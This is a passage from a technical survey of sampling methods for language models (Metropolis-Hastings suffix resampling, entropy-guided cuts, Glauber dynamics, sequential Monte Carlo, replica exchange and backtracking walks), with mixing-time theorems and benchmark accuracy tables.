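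For example, suppose the tenth token determines which of two approaches the response takes, and the base model takes the first approach 90 per cent of the time. Responses that take the second approach have a reward 3.04β higher than those that take the first, and nothing else affects the reward. The target distribution then gives the second approach a probability of 0.7, so a chain that starts with a sample from the base model has to raise this probability from 0.1 to 0.7.

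| Proposal | Steps to a distance of 0.05 | Tokens generated, in full responses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform cut | 1,739 | about 870 |
| Uniform cut, with a full rewrite one step in ten | 159 | about 87 |
| Cut at position i with probability proportional to 1/i | 44 | about 38 |
| Full rewrite every time | 17 | 17 |

None of these proposals requires the model's token probabilities, but if responses varied in length, the acceptance ratio for the third would need a correction. Full rewrites do best here because the remaining 990 tokens don't affect the reward. If they did, each full rewrite would discard any progress made on them.

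The bottleneck is a problem here because the base model and the target assign different probabilities to the approaches. If the reward did not favor any approach over another, the first draw would already choose each one with the right probability, and a chain that almost never switched would still give correct samples. Its mixing time would still be long, because mixing time is defined by the worst starting point.

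### Cutting where the model is uncertain

Zhou and colleagues designed a sampler, Entropy-Cut Metropolis-Hastings, to find the important choices automatically from the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution. Entropy is zero when one token has probability 1, and log m when the probability is split equally among m tokens. It often stays high for several tokens after a real decision while the model works out the consequences, so the sampler identifies decisions by a rise in entropy. The jump at a position is the increase in entropy from the previous position, or zero if entropy falls.

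In the experiments, the probability of cutting at a position is proportional to the fourth power of its jump. Suppose a response of 1,000 tokens has one jump of 2 nats and 200 jumps of 0.3 nats. The sampler cuts at the large jump 91 per cent of the time. It would cut there 3 per cent of the time if the probability were proportional to the jump itself, and 0.1 per cent of the time if it chose the position uniformly.

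The cut probabilities enter the acceptance ratio as they do for the priority cut of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, with the fourth powers of the jumps in place of the perplexities. For a reward tilt in which the base model writes the new text, the ratio is

R = exp((r′ − r)/β) × (sum of the fourth powers of the jumps in y) / (the same sum for y′)

The sampler needs next-token probabilities to compute these sums, so unlike QAlign, it can't run on a model that returns only text. It also never cuts where the jump is zero. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding a small constant to the weight of every position would ensure the chain can reach every response.

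### The reasoning-tree theorem

To compare entropy cuts with uniform cuts, Zhou and colleagues represent the possible responses as a tree in which every path from the root is a sequence of T tokens. At a branch node, more than one token can come next. At every other node, the next token is fixed. They assume that the tree is approximately symmetric, with a number η that measures the departure from symmetry:

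- The target probability of every path is within a factor of e^η of the uniform probability.
- After any prefix, the proposal gives every continuation at least e^(−η) times its uniform probability.
- Entropy jumps by the same amount at every branch node and never jumps anywhere else.
- The subtrees below a branch node all have the same shape, so every path has the same number k of branch nodes.

Under these conditions, the mixing time with entropy cuts is at most of order

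e^(2η) k log(1/ε)

With uniform cuts, the number of steps needed is at least a constant times T/b, where b is the position of the first branch node and is at most T/2. For a perfectly symmetric tree with k = 5, b = 10 and T = 1,000, the chain comes within 0.05 of the target in at most 15 steps with entropy cuts, compared with at least 60 with uniform cuts.

The proof of the upper bound uses only cuts at the first branch node, which happen with probability 1/k. Such a cut rewrites every choice in the response, so it acts like a step of an independence sampler whose largest weight is at most e^(2η). The earlier bound for independence samplers then holds with k e^(2η) in place of W. The lower bound holds because at least one option at the first branch has a target probability of at most one half, and the probability that the chain leaves the set of responses with that option is at most b/T per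 step.

The upper bound does not count any progress from cuts at later branches. An independence sampler, which rewrites the whole response at every step, would always cut at the first branch, so the same argument would give it a smaller upper bound of e^(2η) log(1/ε). The theorem is therefore a good reason to prefer entropy cuts to uniform cuts, but not to prefer them to an independence sampler. Any advantage over an independence sampler must come from asymmetric cases, where good endings are rare and worth keeping.

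### Do entropy jumps mark decisions?

Zhou and colleagues tested this on the MATH500 problems. They generated one solution to each problem and picked five positions from the top tenth of jumps and five from the bottom tenth. From each position they had the model rewrite the rest 16 times. On average, the number of distinct final answers was 63 per cent of the number of rewrites after large jumps and 47 per cent after small ones. The texts also differed more after large jumps, with a normalised edit distance of 0.287 compared with 0.216. These differences are moderate, and rewriting from a position with almost no jump still often changed the answer. The researchers do not mention matching the two groups by position, although an earlier cut leaves more room for the answer to change.

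They also had GPT-5.6 Sol label cut positions without knowing which sampler had chosen them. It counted a position as a decision point if the solution could have taken a different method or a different substantive step there. On MATH500, 19.6 per cent of entropy cuts and 5.6 per cent of uniform cuts fell on decision points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the figures were 29.0 and 9.3 per cent. Entropy cuts were about three times as likely to fall on decision points, but most still did not, whereas the theorem assumes that all of them do.

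Each sampler also made only about 12 proposals per problem in the MATH500 runs these cuts came from. At these rates, an average run would have reopened about 2.4 decisions with entropy cuts and 0.7 with uniform cuts.

### Results on benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues compared the samplers on five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The target was the power distribution with α = 4, or α = 5 for HumanEval. The samplers generated each response in blocks of 192 tokens, up to 3,072 tokens, and took ten Metropolis-Hastings steps after each block. For GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and AIME26 (30 competition problems), they doubled the block length and the maximum length. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ordinary sampling, uniform cuts and entropy cuts, in that order. Scores are averaged over 64 runs for AIME26 and 8 runs for the other benchmarks.

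| Model | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond | AIME26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.9 / 67.4 / 71.9 | 33.0 / 66.8 / 68.9 | 29.4 / 29.4 / 30.2 | 2.0 / 8.2 / 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.1 / 73.1 / 79.0 | 31.0 / 59.8 / 59.9 | 29.0 / 32.4 / 34.1 | 4.8 / 9.5 / 13.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.5 / 79.5 / 80.2 | 47.6 / 75.8 / 79.3 | 31.7 / 38.8 / 40.0 | 3.2 / 9.5 / 10.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 42.9 / 49.1 / 49.7 | 40.5 / 64.9 / 65.6 | 27.8 / 31.8 / 32.8 | 0.6 / 2.9 / 3.1 |
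| Phi-4-mini | 55.5 / 68.7 / 68.8 | 39.9 / 67.9 / 68.4 | 30.7 / 32.0 / 33.3 | 3.5 / 8.0 / 8.7 |

Entropy cuts scored higher than uniform cuts in all 20 comparisons, but the median gain was only 0.9 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues ran significance tests for two of the models on three of the benchmarks. The gain was significant in two of these six cases: Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 and Qwen3-8B-Base on HumanEval. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on HumanEval, uniform cuts scored slightly higher in the runs used for the test. The two samplers had similar running times.

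A comparison with independent responses is more relevant to the choice between partial and full rewrites. For the same six cases, Zhou and colleagues had best-of-n generate at least as many tokens as the entropy-cut sampler, then selected the response with the highest average log-probability per token. Entropy cuts scored higher in all six cases, and the differences were significant on MATH500 and HumanEval. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, for example, entropy cuts scored 78.8 per cent and best-of-n scored 75.7 per cent. When best-of-n sampled at low temperature instead, it scored higher than entropy cuts on HumanEval with the same model (61.0 against 58.9 per cent), but the difference was not significant.

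Guo and colleagues also tested the choice of position. Their approximate sampler is likewise more likely to choose uncertain positions. When they chose positions at random instead, accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 38.4 to 33.3 per cent, a difference of about ten questions, while accuracy on MATH500 and HumanEval changed little. They also compared rewriting only the current block with going back to earlier blocks. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, going back raised the GPQA score from 38.4 to 42.4 per cent but lowered the HumanEval score from 62.2 to 60.4 per cent. They suggest that mistakes in scientific reasoning carry over from early blocks, while mistakes in code tend to be local. These results are from single runs at the best of several settings, so the pattern is only suggestive.

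None of these scores measures the distance from the target distribution. The entropy-cut responses had higher log-probabilities under the base model than the uniform-cut responses, and the power distribution favors responses with higher log-probabilities. But the experiments do not test the predicted mixing times, because the theorem assumes that the whole text is one block, while the experiments used the staged sampler of Karan and Du, in which early tokens receive many of their cuts while the text is still short.

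### How far the theorem applies to a reward tilt

The lower bound for uniform cuts applies to any reward, as long as the first b tokens settle some choice and one of the options has a target probability of at most one half. Even an accurate reward model does not make a uniform cut fall near the beginning more often.

The upper bound is harder to transfer to a reward-tilted target. Its proof uses the first two symmetry conditions only to limit the largest weight. When the base model generates the proposals, that weight is W from the previous section, and the bound becomes W k log(1/ε). For a strong tilt, W can be far too large for the bound to be useful.

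Rewards may also be far from uniform. Faria and Smith scored 1,024 responses to each of nine randomly chosen GSM8K problems and found that the rewards formed two clusters, which a mixture of two Gaussians fitted well. They saw this pattern with all three of their reward models, and suspect that training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses causes it. Two clusters need not be a problem. If the spread within each cluster is small, W is at most about 5 when 20 per cent of the base model's responses fall into the better cluster, but can approach 100 when only 1 per cent do. The clusters create a bottleneck for suffix resampling if the opening of a response determines which cluster it belongs to, but not if a mistake in the last few lines does.

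The assumption about entropy is the least secure for a reward tilt. A jump in entropy shows where the base model is uncertain, but the reward may depend on a choice the base model is nearly certain about. Suppose the base model complies with a harmful request 98 per cent of the time and refuses 2 per cent, and the reward strongly favours refusing. The entropy of that choice is 0.098 nats, while a later choice among ten equally likely adjectives has 2.3 nats. If both jumps start from zero, the sampler is about 300,000 times as likely to cut at the adjective. Cutting at entropy jumps would therefore make this bottleneck much worse than cutting uniformly does.

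Guo and colleagues warn that in dialogue and open-ended writing, high entropy often reflects freedom of style. The benchmarks above all have checkable answers, so they cannot show whether entropy cuts help there.

### Changing one token at a time

A sampler that edits single tokens can change any token without changing the rest, so early positions are no harder to reach than late ones. Its bottlenecks come from dependencies between tokens. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest such sampler, Glauber dynamics. Each step picks one of n positions at random, masks its token and draws a replacement from the model's prediction at temperature τ, with no acceptance step.

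As the two-token example showed, a masked model's predictions need not fit any distribution over whole sentences. Sana and colleagues measured this by changing the same two tokens in both possible orders and adding up the log-probability ratios along each route. If the predictions came from a single distribution, the two totals would be equal. The totals differed by an average of 0.64 to 0.80 nats in five masked models and were equal in GPT-2, the control.

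The fast-mixing theorem depends on how strongly tokens influence each other. For two positions i and j, take the largest change in the prediction at i, in total variation distance, that a change to the token at j can cause. Add these influences over all j, and let I be the largest such sum for any i. If I is below 1, then

t_mix(ε) ≤ n/(1 − I) × (log n + log(1/ε))

To prove this, Sana and colleagues run two copies of the chain that always update the same position and share random numbers so that they agree as often as possible. If the copies differ at one position, each step has probability 1/n of updating that position and removing the difference. Updates at other positions create new differences at a total rate of at most I/n per step. When I is below 1, differences disappear faster than they appear. With n = 100, I = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 1,520 steps, or about 15 updates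 per token.

High temperatures flatten the predictions and so reduce I. But on a 14-token sentence, Sana and colleagues estimated that I for BERT is still at least 1.04 at a temperature of 10, where the output is a random string of words. In practice, chains mix quickly at much lower temperatures. Sana and colleagues also ran pairs of chains on RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, starting from unrelated passages, and recorded when the two texts became identical. At low temperatures, this typically did not happen within 10,000 steps. It began to happen quickly at a temperature of about 1.5 to 2, and at higher temperatures for longer texts. Above 2, the models produce nonsense, so chains start to mix quickly at about the temperature where the text stops being usable.

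At low temperatures, the chain can stay in one region for a very long time. Suppose that every edit that leaves a region replaces the model's preferred token with one whose score is at least Δ lower. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the chain leaves with probability at most V exp(−Δ/τ) per step. If the region holds at most half of the stationary probability, the mixing time for a distance of 1/4 is at least

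exp(Δ/τ)/(4V)

Halving the temperature squares the exponential factor, much as halving the step size does in Du and colleagues' bound for gradient proposals.

Sana and colleagues looked for such traps in 30 BERT chains of 10,000 steps at a temperature of 1. They found 17, which lasted 671 steps on average. The longest, a string of 15 full stops, lasted 4,950 steps. The theorem's condition held exactly in only four of the traps, and the bound was very loose even there. For the full stops, it guaranteed only that the mixing time was at least 0.014 steps. In the other 13 traps, at least one token was not the model's most likely prediction, but the surrounding words held the sentence in place. One chain spent more than 3,000 steps moving among variants of a sentence about population density.

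The chain can also drift into a region and get stuck there. Sana and colleagues sampled 200 texts of 100 tokens, each containing exactly 90 exclamation marks. At temperatures of 0.5 and 1, the next update would on average increase the number of exclamation marks in every one of these texts. They conclude that the time to escape the region grows exponentially with text length, although 200 samples cannot rule out an easier route out.

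### Which rewards create bottlenecks

In a reward-tilted target, β acts on the reward as temperature acts on the scores. If every route out of a region passes through a response whose reward is lower by d, the probability of accepting the move to that response contains a factor of exp(−d/β). Single-token edits have to pass through such responses whenever several words must change together, as in the earlier example of Paris and Rome. Suffix resampling mostly avoids this, but it has to replace everything after the cut.

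With a uniform cut, every proposal rewrites the last token, but only a fraction j/T of proposals rewrite the token at position j. The method therefore suits rewards that depend mainly on how a response ends. It works worst when the reward depends on a choice made in the opening that the base model usually gets wrong, such as whether to refuse, which language to use or how to read an ambiguous question.

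The opening becomes harder to change as the chain improves the rest of the response. Suppose the reward also depends on many later details, with σ/β = 3. Once the chain has reached its target, the Gaussian formula for fresh candidates gives an acceptance rate of 3.4 per cent for complete rewrites. If the cut point is chosen uniformly from 1,000 tokens, it falls among the first ten once in 100 proposals, so the chain accepts a new opening about once in 2,900 proposals. Full rewrites are therefore most likely to succeed early in a run, before the chain has improved the ending.

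A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct causes a different problem. All wrong responses have the same reward, so the chain accepts every move between them, apart from the effect of the length factor. Until the chain samples a correct response, the reward provides no information about which openings could lead to one.

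## Can intermediate targets or parallel chains shorten the run?

A reward defined only for complete responses cannot guide a sampler while the text is unfinished. Suppose a response consists of T choices between two equally likely options, and only one of the 2^T possible responses is good. The base model produces that response once in 2^T draws on average, or about once in a billion when T = 30. Suffix resampling is no faster, because all the other responses are equally bad.

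A sampler could do far better if it used the lookahead factor L(s) of each beginning s, which is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's continuations of s. If bad responses contribute nothing to the average, L(s) drops to zero as soon as s contains a wrong choice, so the sampler reaches the good response in 30 choices.

Rohatgi and colleagues generalize this difference in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. Rejection sampling, which draws complete responses until it accepts one, takes a number of draws proportional to the largest weight W. Sampling token by token with exact values of L takes time proportional to T times the largest ratio of target to base probability for any single token. In the example, W is 2^T and the largest single-token ratio is 2.

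L is as hard to compute as the normaliser Z, because the two are equal before the first token. Practical methods therefore estimate L, replace it with a score that is easier to compute, or run several chains so that a bad beginning has less effect.

### Sampling block by block

Karan and Du designed their sampler for the power distribution, which has a natural score for unfinished text, the text's own log-probability. Their method works in stages:

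1. The model extends the current text by a block of B tokens.
2. The sampler takes m Metropolis-Hastings steps. Each step picks a cut uniformly from all the text so far and rewrites everything from there to the end of the current block. The target at this stage is proportional to p(s)^α over texts s of the current length.
3. The sampler keeps the resulting text and returns to the first operation, until the response is complete.

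Each stage starts from a text that already roughly suits the target. Karan and Du sample proposals from the model at temperature 1/α, which they found works best for reasoning, and the acceptance ratio corrects for this choice.

When the text has k blocks, a rewrite replaces kB/2 tokens on average. Over m steps in each of T/B stages, this adds up to about mT²/(4B) tokens, or mT/(4B) times as many as ordinary generation. With ten steps per block, blocks of 192 tokens and an average response of 679 tokens, this factor is 8.84. The approximation omits the first draft of each block and rounds the sum down. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller count of 1 + m(T/B + 1)/4, which is about 12 for the same settings. This factor grows with length and reaches 43.5 at 3,072 tokens.

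Working in stages also resamples the opening more often. With 16 blocks of 192 tokens and ten steps per block, the cut falls within the first ten tokens 1.8 times on average. Suffix resampling on complete responses of the same length would average 0.28 such cuts while rewriting the same amount of text. However, most of the staged sampler's cuts near the opening happen while the text is short, so it accepts or rejects those new openings based on only the few hundred tokens after them.

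That judgement can be wrong. Ji and colleagues give an example in which a model answers "what is 2 + 2" by planning with probability 0.4 or by guessing with probability 0.6. Planning leads to the right answer 95 per cent of the time and guessing 55 per cent. With α = 4, the target for the first token alone gives guessing a probability of 0.835. The target over complete responses gives planning 0.55, because the response that plans and then answers correctly has a base probability of 0.38, more than either response that guesses. A stage that ended after the first token would usually leave the chain with guessing, the less probable opening under the target over complete responses. Later stages can correct this only if they run long enough.

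The table gives Karan and Du's results for ordinary sampling, low-temperature sampling, power sampling and GRPO, in that order. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning method, used here to train the model on mathematics problems. The first three columns show percentage accuracy. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 everyday requests, and its score is the percentage of answers that GPT-4-turbo rates above its own, adjusted for answer length.

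| Model | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 / 69.0 / 74.8 / 78.5 | 32.9 / 51.2 / 57.3 / 53.7 | 27.8 / 35.3 / 38.9 / 39.9 | 1.6 / 2.1 / 2.9 / 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 / 62.8 / 70.6 / 74.0 | 32.9 / 52.4 / 62.2 / 56.1 | 27.8 / 30.3 / 31.8 / 35.4 | 7.1 / 5.3 / 8.6 / 7.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 / 47.8 / 50.8 / 40.6 | 21.3 / 58.5 / 73.2 / 13.4 | 27.3 / 29.3 / 36.4 / 35.9 | 14.8 / 18.2 / 17.7 / 16.7 |

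Power sampling comes close to GRPO on mathematics with the Qwen models and beats it on programming with all three models. But low-temperature sampling, which needs no chain, achieves most of power sampling's gain over ordinary sampling in several cases. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it achieves 19.4 points of the 25.2-point gain.

Increasing the number of steps from zero to two raised MATH500 accuracy by 3 to 4 points, and going from two to ten added at most another 3 to 4 points. Accuracy stayed roughly flat beyond ten steps, which does not necessarily mean that the chain had reached its target. Power sampling also produced more varied answers than GRPO. When a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was correct, power sampling kept improving with more attempts, while GRPO levelled off.

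Using the same stages with a reward model requires a score for unfinished text. The reward model could score the fragments itself, but it was trained on complete responses and may score fragments inaccurately. Giving every fragment the same score would make the early stages useless, since they would only sample from the base model. As long as the last stage uses the true reward on complete responses, inaccurate fragment scores don't change the distribution the chain converges to, but they do give the last stage a worse starting point.

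### Growing many responses at once

Sequential Monte Carlo uses intermediate targets too, but it replaces the single chain with a population of n partial responses. He and colleagues, in *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling*, derive its weights for several targets, including a reward tilt. All n partial responses start from the prompt with equal weights. The sampler then repeats these operations:

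1. Extend each partial response s to a longer text s′, using a proposal q.
2. Multiply its weight by [p(s′|s)/q(s′|s)] × exp((r(s′) − r(s))/β).
3. If the weights have become uneven, draw n partial responses from the population with probability proportional to weight, allowing repeats, and make all weights equal again.

The sampler ends by returning one of the responses with probability proportional to its weight. If the base model is the proposal, the first factor is 1 and only the change in score matters. The score changes along a response add up to its final reward plus a constant shared by all responses. Without the third operation, the method would therefore be weighted resampling of n complete responses.

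Drawing again from the population reduces the computation needed. Suppose the example with 30 choices is run with 20 partial responses, and each fragment s is scored by β log L(s). About half the population goes wrong at each choice and is replaced by copies of the rest. The run fails only if all 20 go wrong at the same choice, which has a probability of about 0.00003 over the whole run. The run makes 600 choices, while independent responses would need about 30 billion.

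The same mechanism does harm when the scores for fragments are misleading. For example, an answer that sets out a mistaken view before refuting it may score badly halfway through. Sequential Monte Carlo would probably drop the answer at that point, and it can't recover a beginning it has dropped.

Zhao and colleagues address this with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns a function ψ(s) to estimate L(s). The ratio ψ(s′)/ψ(s) replaces the factor exp((r(s′) − r(s))/β), and exp(r/β) replaces ψ at the end of the response. If ψ were exact and the proposal followed it, all weights would stay equal and every member of the population would be an exact sample from the tilted target. If ψ is inaccurate, the output still approaches the target as n grows, but n may have to be very large.

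The obvious way to train such a function is regression. In a popular version described by Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model completes many beginnings, and a function is fitted to predict exp(r/β) from the beginning. This moves the search for good responses from each prompt to a training run whose compute is shared across many prompts. Their rarity is still a problem, because training data with no good completions of a beginning gives no evidence that they exist.

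### Power-SMC

For the power distribution, the weight factor for a new token v is p(v|s)^α/q(v|s). Azizi and colleagues prove that, among proposals that don't look ahead, sampling at temperature 1/α makes this factor as stable as possible. The factor then equals

Σ_v p(v|s)^α, with the sum over the whole vocabulary

so it does not depend on which token the proposal draws. It does depend on s. With α = 4, the factor is 1 if the model is certain of the next token and 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8 if two tokens are equally likely. A partial response that passes through one more such choice than another loses a factor of 8 in weight, and over hundreds of tokens a few partial responses come to hold almost all of it.

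Power-SMC limits this in two ways. It raises the exponent gradually from 1 to α over the first 100 tokens, so that the weights don't separate before the responses differ. It also computes the effective sample size every 64 tokens to measure how evenly the weights are spread. This is 1 divided by the sum of the squared normalised weights, so it is n when the weights are equal and 1 when a single response has all the weight. If the effective sample size falls below n/2, Power-SMC draws a new population.

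Azizi and colleagues ran it with 64 partial responses on four models and four benchmarks. It had the highest accuracy of the training-free methods in 13 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, it solved 71.5 per cent of problems, compared with 70.6 for block-by-block Metropolis-Hastings and 62.8 for low-temperature sampling. It took 1.61 times as long as ordinary generation, while the chain took 28.3 times as long. Across the four benchmarks with this model, they report that it was 7 to 40 times as fast as the chain.

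These reductions are in waiting time, but Power-SMC generates more text than the chain. To return one response, it generates the text of 64, compared with 9 to 12 for the chain at Karan and Du's settings. A GPU with spare capacity can generate the 64 in parallel, but on a busy server they would displace other users' requests. Azizi and colleagues' estimate of the chain's computation also depends on their assumption of 64-token blocks. By their formula, the chain generates 83 times as much text as ordinary sampling at 2,048 tokens, but 192-token blocks would reduce that to 30 times.

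Removing resampling lowered MATH500 accuracy with Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 76.2 to 72.6 per cent, and applying the full exponent from the first token lowered it to 74.0. Resampling and the exponent schedule therefore both seem to matter, at least in this setting. On average, only about 14 of the 64 partial responses survived each resampling. A few such rounds can leave all 64 with the same opening, and unlike a Metropolis-Hastings chain, Power-SMC never goes back to rewrite it.

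Longer reasoning may expose that weakness. In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Power-SMC against their own method. On the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, Power-SMC solved 61.7 per cent of problems with Qwen3-4B, while ordinary sampling solved 70.7 per cent. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 65.0 and 72.7 per cent. On MATH500 with Qwen3-4B, they found no gain from Power-SMC, whereas Azizi and colleagues had found a gain of 4.2 points with the same model. Ordinary sampling scored 83.3 per cent in one of these studies and 73.6 in the other, so differences in set-up alone shift scores by more than most of the gains under discussion.

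### Letting chains exchange responses

A strongly tilted chain rarely changes the opening of a good response, while a mildly tilted chain changes openings easily but seldom holds a response good enough to return. Replica exchange runs both together, usually with other chains at intermediate tilts, and occasionally proposes that two chains with adjacent tilts swap responses.

For a reward tilt, let the chains have tilt constants β₁ > β₂ > …, and suppose that neighbours with constants β_k and β_{k+1} hold responses with rewards r_k and r_{k+1}. The Metropolis-Hastings rule for the pair accepts the swap with probability

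min(1, exp((1/β_{k+1} − 1/β_k)(r_k − r_{k+1})))

The base model's probabilities and both normalisers cancel from the swap probability. If the mildly tilted chain has the response with the higher reward, the chains always swap. If β is 2 for the mildly tilted chain and 1 for the strongly tilted one, and their responses have rewards of 1 and 3 respectively, they swap with probability exp(−1) = 0.37. A swap requires no new text or reward evaluation. Each chain keeps its own target, so a user returns the response from the most strongly tilted chain. Unlike the staged methods, swapping between chains doesn't require scoring unfinished text.

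Under the Gaussian model of rewards, the chain with σ/β = 3 in the earlier example accepted a new ten-token opening about once in 2,900 proposals. A chain with σ/β = 1 would accept one about once in 210. If chains with σ/β of 1, 2 and 3 ran in parallel, neighbouring chains would accept 48 per cent of proposed swaps in the long run. New openings could then pass from the weakly tilted chain to the strongly tilted one, with their endings improved along the way.

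However, swaps only move existing responses between chains. If every chain's candidates were new responses from the base model, the method would still be a rule for choosing among independent draws, and the lower limit that Kurennoy and colleagues proved for such rules would apply however many chains it used. Only the partial rewrites within each chain could let the method get below that limit.

Theodoropoulos and colleagues built such a sampler for the power distribution, with a ladder of exponents instead of values of β. It grows the text block by block, and all chains have the same maximum length. They also fixed a flaw in earlier code that let a rewrite shorten a response but never lengthen it again. They space the exponents so that all neighbouring pairs swap about equally often, because if one pair rarely swapped, samples would rarely move between the parts of the ladder on either side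 of it.

With Qwen3-8B, this raised accuracy on MATH500 to 88.0 per cent, compared with 83.9 for ordinary sampling and 82.2 for the single chain of Karan and Du. Two other comparisons test whether the swaps help. The first gave a single chain enough extra steps to generate as many tokens as the whole ladder. The second ran the same ladder without swaps and returned the response with the highest log-likelihood.

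| Qwen3-8B, accuracy in per cent | With swaps | One longer chain | Ladder without swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 88.0 | 85.6 | 86.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.1 | 59.1 | 57.6 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 78.3 | 75.3 | 76.7 |

The ladder with swaps did better than the one without in every comparison, including with Qwen3-4B. The margins are small, though, and on AIME it solved only one more problem out of 60. The evidence for an effect comes more from the consistent direction of the differences than from the size of any one of them.

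Running four chains with Qwen3-8B took 3 per cent longer than running one, because the GPU updated them together. However, it needed 3.7 times as much memory for the model's stored intermediate results. With the newer Qwen3.5-9B, running three chains took 72 per cent longer than running one. The swaps took about 0.1 per cent of the total time in both cases.

He and colleagues exchange between lengths instead of tilts. Their first chain holds texts of one block, the next holds texts of two, and so on. When two neighbours exchange, the longer text loses its last block and the shorter one gains a new block from the model. Let a be the amount by which the new block changes the score of its text, and b the amount that the removed block had contributed to the other. If the base model writes the blocks, the sampler accepts with probability

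min(1, exp((a − b)/β))

This version does need a score for unfinished text. He and colleagues tested it without a reward model, using the power distribution and a bonus for passages in which the model was confident of its next tokens. This bonus is easy to calculate for unfinished text. Without it, replica exchange solved 74.6 per cent of MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and sequential Monte Carlo solved 77.0 per cent. With a well-chosen bonus, the figures rose to 77.4 and 77.7 per cent. Sequential Monte Carlo was more accurate with a single attempt, but its population had largely collapsed, so more attempts helped it little, and replica exchange overtook it when several attempts counted.

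Both methods improved faster with extra computation than the block-by-block chain did. But best-of-n, which keeps the response with the highest likelihood out of n, beat the chain and replica exchange and matched sequential Monte Carlo. Azizi and colleagues had found that best-of-64 did worse than Power-SMC in all six of their comparisons. A likely reason for the difference is that they drew their 64 responses from the unaltered base model, while He and colleagues give a temperature of 0.25 as their default. Best-of-n at low temperature may be enough for someone who wants one correct answer, but it does not sample from the target, so it is unsuitable when the proportions of different responses matter.

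### Allowing the sampler to go back

Small errors also accumulate in token-by-token sampling with an estimate of L. Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes a, b or c with equal probability at each position, and a target that forbids c, leaving a and b equally likely. Suppose the estimate is exact except that it is 10 per cent too high for every beginning that ends in a. The sampler then chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1 = 0.524 at each position. The total variation distance from the target is about 0.19 over 100 tokens and about 0.55 over 1,000 tokens.

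Their remedy is a random walk that can delete tokens as well as add them. Write L̂(s) for the estimate. At each step the walk stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it does one of two things:

- It appends a token v, with probability proportional to p(v|s) × L̂(s followed by v).
- It deletes the last token, with probability proportional to L̂(s).

We can find the walk's long-run distribution by linking each beginning to every text that is one token longer and giving the link strength p(s′) L̂(s′), where s′ is the longer text. Multiplying the weights above by p(s) shows that, from any text, the walk follows each link with probability proportional to its strength. Such a walk has a stationary distribution in which each text's probability is proportional to the total strength of its links. A complete response has only one link, and if L̂ equals exp(r/β) for complete responses, that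 link has strength p(y) exp(r(y)/β), which is the tilted target up to a constant. So in the long run the walk visits complete responses in exactly the right proportions, even if every estimate for an unfinished text is wrong.

The walk generalises one that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 to turn approximate counting into approximate sampling. Their walk is the special case where the base distribution is uniform and every response is either allowed or forbidden.

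Deleting tokens slows the walk. With exact values of L, the weights for appending add up to L(s), which is also the weight for deleting. The walk therefore moves forward and back equally often, so it takes on the order of T² moves to advance T tokens. In the long run, it spends only about 1/(2T) of its time at complete responses.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove a guarantee for imperfect estimates. They assume that every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true L, in either direction, and that the reward of complete responses is exact. Ignoring logarithms of T, a number of steps of order

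T² (1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ)

is then enough. After that many steps, the walk is at a complete response with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)T), and the distribution of that response is within total variation distance δ of the target. If the walk stops at an unfinished text, one runs it again. The error no longer grows with length, which is what ordinary token-by-token sampling could not achieve.

Because of the fourth power, estimates that are off by a factor of two raise the bound on the number of steps 16-fold, and a factor of ten raises it 10,000-fold. Learned functions rarely come with an error guarantee for every possible beginning, so Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a result that assumes only a limit on the average error over typical target responses. It requires on the order of T⁵ steps, which is 10¹⁵ for 1,000 tokens, and guarantees only that the sampler doesn't undersample typical target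 responses too badly. Treating whole blocks as single moves makes T much smaller, but the sampler then has to choose among far more options at each move.

In experiments with the three-letter task and a learned estimate, the walk had a lower KL divergence from the target than token-by-token sampling, and its advantage grew with length. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. The error in the distribution of response lengths was 69.8 for the walk and 92.2 for token-by-token sampling, with standard errors of 8.0 and 6.6. The two methods were about equal on the types of test case and the share of distinct outputs. These runs stopped at the first complete response, which saves time but which the theorem does not cover, and all the rewards only marked a response as valid or invalid. The results are better evidence for the claim about accumulating errors than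 for the method's use with a learned reward model.

### Sampling the future, or writing ahead

One can also estimate L afresh at every decision, as Ji and colleagues do for the power distribution. Their experiments used eight candidate tokens with eight continuations each. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, this solved 70.8 per cent of problems, compared with 70.6 for the Metropolis-Hastings chain. On HumanEval it solved 75.6 per cent, compared with the chain's 62.2. The chain was slowest with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, where their method cut the average time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22.

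The jackknife correction for small samples appears to help, since removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 4.3 per cent. It can't correct for tokens outside the top eight, whose probability the method sets to zero, or for anything after the end of the continuations, which Ji and colleagues often limit to the next block.

A reward model would rule out that saving, because each continuation would have to be finished before it could be scored. With eight tokens, eight continuations each and a decision every 192 tokens, a response of 1,000 tokens would require 384 scored completions. Even that may be too few for a strong tilt. If none of the eight continuations from the only useful opening is one of the rare good ones, the sampler may abandon that opening.

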